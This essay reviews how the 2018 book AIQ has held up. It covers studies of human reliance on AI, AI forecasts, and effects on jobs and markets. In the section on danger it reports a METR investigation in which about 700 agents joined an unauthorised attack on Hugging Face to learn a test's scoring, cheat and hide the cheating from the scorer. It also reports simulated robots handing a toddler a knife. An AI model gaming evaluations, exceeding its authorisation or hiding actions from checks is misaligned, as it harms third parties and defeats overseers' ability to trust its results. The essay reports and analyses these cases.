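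The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' readings would have scored 0.88. But seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though they took them into account, moving their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve the radiologists' accuracy, so they had something to contribute.

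To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes's rule with two adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable its prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. Someone who follows Bayes's rule has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists had a smaller *b* than *d*, so they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, a mistake known as automation neglect. They also double counted, because they treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read. In the earlier example, a second positive mammogram raised a woman's chance of cancer to 39% only because the two tests were independent.

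Neglect alone would only waste some of the AI's help, but double counting can make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI. The researchers therefore recommend sending most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist working with the AI. They calculate that many more cases should go to both if radiologists combined the evidence correctly.

The results are mixed for *AIQ*. The radiologists made just the kind of mistake that Polson and Scott want to correct, and correcting it would be valuable. But the radiologists had already learned how the AI worked and how accurate it was, seen 50 examples of its output and passed a comprehension test. Every radiologist got this preparation, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped, only that it was not enough.

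Other researchers have found people giving AI too little weight. The 2026 experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also points to this pattern, called automation neglect. Dermatologists were even more reluctant to change their answers in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They switched to the AI's answer only about 10% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer about 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

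### Can people learn to use AI better?

The most direct test of the book's claim is to teach some people about AI and not others. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, ran this test on pupils in their last year of high school. Some pupils, chosen at random, read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the pupils then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary, the text did make pupils ignore more of the correct suggestions. Those who read it seem to have become more suspicious of ChatGPT without getting better at telling when it was wrong.

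Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) report better results from a two-hour workshop in a French middle school in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. Pupils learned how language models fail and practised using them, checking the answers and rewriting the questions. Two days later, pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Some of the suggested questions lacked important information, and pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. After accepting one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final scores were also slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3, an effect size (*g*) of about 0.3.

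These results don't establish that practice works and reading does not. The French researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. Two days is also too short to show a lasting habit.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them could consult normal ChatGPT recommendations on six invented cases. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Average scores were 84.9% with the normal advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Consulting the advice was optional, but about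 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. The training did not make them immune to flawed advice, though they might have done even worse without it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

The evidence on people who use AI correctly is more encouraging, but it has the same gap. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports a trial of 58 physicians in which those with GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning and those with conventional resources scored 43%. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* explains that all of them had first taken a course in using language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial of 50 physicians that found almost no benefit: 76% with a language model and 74% without. The model alone scored 16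 points higher than the physicians without it. The Pakistani physicians had far more room to improve, and the cases and models may not have been comparable, so the course may not explain the difference between the trials.

People may learn more about when to trust an AI from using it than from a lecture. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), people got better over repeated trials at judging when an AI was right, even when the researchers had distorted or reversed its confidence ratings.

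*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested whether practising with an AI makes people better calibrated, so that when they say they are 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time. The researchers asked 300 novices to judge whether pictures of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, let them practise with an AI that was 94% accurate, then tested them without it. Some novices saw probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy, most of them close to 0% or 100%, and their calibration did not improve. Others saw more cautious probabilities, which understated the AI's accuracy, and their calibration error fell by about a third. The novices were right only about 70% of the time, so the near-certainty that was justified for the AI was a bad example for them to follow. Polson and Scott want people to understand a machine's probabilities, but the most accurate probabilities are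 not necessarily the best for teaching.

### AI in hospitals over months and years

Most of these experiments lasted hours or days. The best large trial of AI in ordinary medical practice is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or screening with AI. The AI sorted the scans for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists look for cancers.

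Radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% under standard screening, and 1.5% of healthy women in both groups had false alarms. Earlier results had shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%, as ICT&Health reports in *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that come to light before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

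By these rates, screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and about 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000 with AI, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared within two years. Finding some of them early will have helped, but others might never have caused harm.

MASAI is strong evidence that a screening service can do better with AI, and it divided the work in roughly the way the meta-analysis supports. It cannot show synergy, because no group of women had their scans read by AI alone. It also did not test whether the radiologists' own skills changed.

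A field study gives a better view of how doctors' habits change. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system phased in US-approved software for finding blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. By then, each radiologist was reading almost twice as many scans a month, and patient mortality had not changed.

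The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned the software was usually right, or that they were checking it less carefully. As the override calculation shows, one would need to know how many of the rejections were correct in each year to tell which. Stable mortality is reassuring, but it is an insensitive measure because most reading errors are not fatal.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found growths during colonoscopies without AI, before and after they had started using it. Without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months afterwards, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. With AI, the rate was 25.3%, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead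 to loss of skills in endoscopists*.

Yuichi Mori, the senior author, pointed out that if the doctors had lost skill, some trials that found a benefit from AI may have compared it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But nobody randomly assigned the patients or the periods, so a change in who came for a colonoscopy, or in which patients the doctors examined without AI, could account for some or all of the drop.

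Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that did not find this loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm. Inexperienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. It was 36.3% afterwards, but the patients had also changed, and after adjusting for this the trial found no lasting gain or loss. Experienced doctors' rate stayed at about 27% or 28% throughout. The trial was small, and all the doctors went through the phases in the same order. Each doctor used the AI for only 69 to 312 colonoscopies, so the trial is a poor guide to what will happen to doctors who train with AI from the start.

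## How the book's claims about AI have held up since 2018

Those experiments tested how well people work with the AI they have. Polson and Scott also made claims in *AIQ* about what AI would be able to do, whether it might become dangerous, and how it would affect jobs and companies. They warned readers that they were not "labor economists, policy experts, or soothsayers", and they qualified several claims with "today" or "so far", so those claims could have been true in 2018 and still be a poor guide to 2026.

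### Smart only in their own domains

Polson and Scott's boldest claim was that machines would be smart only in specific domains for the foreseeable future. Their example was a self-driving car that could take someone to a soccer field but not referee the match. That was a fair description of the AI on sale in 2018, but by 2026 general-purpose language models were helping to prove famous theorems and controlling robots.

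On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, as Rubinstein explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

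Polson and Scott's definition of AI as an "illusion of intelligent behavior" doesn't help much here, because a proof is valid whether or not anything understood it. People are still working to understand this one. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, is writing a guide to the proof with help from three companies' models. By 22 November the guide had reached 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. A person and a machine produced the proof together, but nobody measured what either could have done alone, so it is not evidence of synergy.

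Results with robots are much more mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times, kept only its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing tunes on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

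Polson would probably not be surprised that models can't do the laundry. When Chicago Booth asked him in 2018 what machines were bad at, he suggested picking up and tilting hot liquid. Models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't do the laundry have less general intelligence than people do, but they are much too broad to call domain-specific.

Polson was also more open-minded about the future in that interview than he and Scott were in the book. He said there seemed to be no limit to deep learning, in which a computer learns a hierarchy of rules from data. His examples included a fan's program that had written six chapters of the next *Game of Thrones* novel. His view was a better guide to the next eight years than the book's, since today's language models, like that program, use deep learning and learned to write from existing text.

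### Whether anything pointed towards danger

Polson and Scott joked that Alexa "certainly can't turn on you with a kitchen knife". In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested a similar risk by putting Claude models in control of a simulated robot. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The models were nearly always harmless when the researchers described the same situations in text. The researchers designed the tests to bring out failures, so the 30% rate doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a real home.

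The robot's behavior looks more like an accident than a rebellion, because the models often failed to understand their surroundings. This is a good reason to test robots carefully before selling them, but it is weak evidence for Bostrom's worry about machines that understand their surroundings very well.

An incident in July 2026 is more relevant to his argument. During a test of hacking ability, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

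Some of this fits Polson and Scott's account. The investigators did not describe agents that resented people or wanted to rule them. One investigator, Greenblatt (2026), reports in a summary with the same title that the agents tried to hide their cheating from the scoring system but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. People could also read the records afterwards and learn from them, as engineers did with the wreckage of de Havilland's jets.

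However, the incident also fits several steps of Bostrom's argument. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they joined in despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. They did it because it looked useful for getting a good score, which is roughly what one would expect from instrumental convergence. A good score is a modest goal, and there was no malicious builder. The test's designers had included some impossible tasks by mistake, and the agents given them were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. It fits less well that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which is odd if each agent was only trying to raise its own score.

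The incident does not settle whether an AI system that behaves well in minor jobs can be expected to behave well in important ones, a question on which Bostrom disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. These agents misbehaved in a test, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a badly behaved system, but other systems might still wait to misbehave until they had more to gain.

It is also a long way from a security breach to human extinction, since the other steps of Bostrom's argument would still have to hold. Bayes's rule gives a rough idea of how much one incident should change anyone's mind:

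new odds of catastrophe = old odds × P(incident | catastrophe is coming) ÷ P(incident | it is not)

Someone who starts with a 5% probability of catastrophe, and thinks the incident was twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, should raise that probability to about 9.5%. Someone who thinks companies in a hurry would have incidents like this either way should hardly change their estimate.

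According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. That makes the attack harder to dismiss as a freak event, but nobody can calculate how often agents fail without also counting the times they behaved well.

Polson and Scott's literal claim was that nothing available in 2018 made it inevitable that machines would terrorise people. That is still true, but their advice to worry about other things has held up less well. Deep learning was already available in 2018, and it led to agents that attacked a company without anyone asking them to.

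### How remote are the descendants?

Polson and Scott thought that if anyone ever worked out how to build a robot with general intelligence, it might be their readers' remote descendants. Even in 2018 this was hard to reconcile with the expert survey Bostrom had cited, in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century. A student who was 20 when *AIQ* came out will be 52 in 2050. The survey may have had faults, but it would have to be wrong by about a century for "remote descendants" to be right.

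Some forecasters now expect it much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level only a little short of superintelligence.

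The forecasters' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In Bostrom's terms, AI has started to supply some of the optimisation power. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters' simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. One version of their full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

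The AI Futures Project, the group behind these forecasts, has been wrong in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. In the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and they felt somewhat more confident. The big revision came less than three months later. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November.

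Forecasts about robots have a longer history of failure. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

A forecast is useful for showing what well-informed people expect and which evidence would change their minds, but it is hard to score. If somebody gives an event a 50% chance, neither outcome proves them wrong, so judging their calibration requires many forecasts from the same people. These forecasts are also about what AI will be able to do, not whether it will kill anyone. Lifland and colleagues use theirs to argue for an urgent pause or slowdown in AI development, so readers have a reason to check carefully how they reached them.

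Doubts about the 2027 forecast do not make Polson and Scott right about timing. Even if the forecast is 30 years too early, many of the book's readers will still be alive to deal with the problem.

### Jobs

Polson and Scott thought that jobs, accountability and the concentration of wealth were much more plausible worries. They called arguments for a jobless future "so far, completely unsupported by actual evidence", and noted that American jobless claims kept reaching new lows from 2010 to 2017. But they expected AI to push wages down in some areas and up in others, and they supported job training and welfare for people who lost out.

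This has held up fairly well. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll records and found no sign of AI displacing workers across the whole economy. But they did find a growing gap among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others:

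0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. Roughly half of this gap comes from growth in those other occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employment fell mainly in occupations where AI tends to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI tends to complement workers. This fits the book's hopes for people and machines working together, but it also means that employment depends heavily on which kind of AI employers choose.

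It is still unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say it shrinks after accounting for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on youth hiring in the United States and Britain. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports a similarly cautious conclusion from a Statistics Canada study. These findings are compatible, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take a different one.

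Polson and Scott's optimism depends partly on AI staying domain-specific. They compared AI to the power loom, which threatened weavers' jobs, and the car, which threatened the jobs of buggy-whip makers. Those workers could look for jobs that looms and cars could not do. If AI becomes better than top experts at virtually all tasks, this comparison will be much less reassuring, and we cannot use employment figures from 2026 to predict what would happen then.

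### Accountability and market power

The Hugging Face attack supports the book's concern about accountability. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they would cover and could remove any information that was not public. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and praised the company for sharing over a thousand records. It also admitted that the fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its wording. The investigation was probably much better than no outside investigation, but it happened because OpenAI agreed to it.

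Polson and Scott treated accountability, rather than dangerous machines, as the concern. In this case both concerns were about the same event, and better rules for reporting and investigating incidents would help with both.

Polson and Scott were hopeful about market power because they saw AI spreading to small companies, scientists and hobbyists. They were right about the spread. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of American adults were using language models at work by mid-2025. Rubinstein's check of the Riemann proof is a similar example to Koike's cucumber sorter, though it involved harder mathematics. He used Anthropic's software on his university's computers and published the scripts so that anyone could repeat the check.

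But a few companies can own a technology that many people use. The three best models in the humanoid test came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one that OpenAI was using internally. Koike built his sorter with free software, whereas someone who rents access to a company's model depends on that company's prices and rules.

Polson and Scott also argued that dominant companies rarely stay dominant, and gave Nokia, Kodak and BlackBerry as examples. They have a point, since their list of the big companies competing for AI talent included Google, Amazon and Facebook but not OpenAI, or Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. However, turnover among the leading companies does not reduce the power that the leader holds.

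### What the authors have said since

Polson has continued to study why AI succeeds. He and Vadim Sokolov have argued that the success of models with enormous numbers of adjustable parameters is consistent with Bayesian theory, and the University of Chicago's business school covered this work in its magazine in December 2025. The argument helps to explain why such models predict well on new data, when they might have been expected only to memorise their examples, but it does not address what goals an AI agent might pursue. Searches found no later statement by Polson or Scott on existential risk, so it is unclear whether the events of 2026 have changed their minds.
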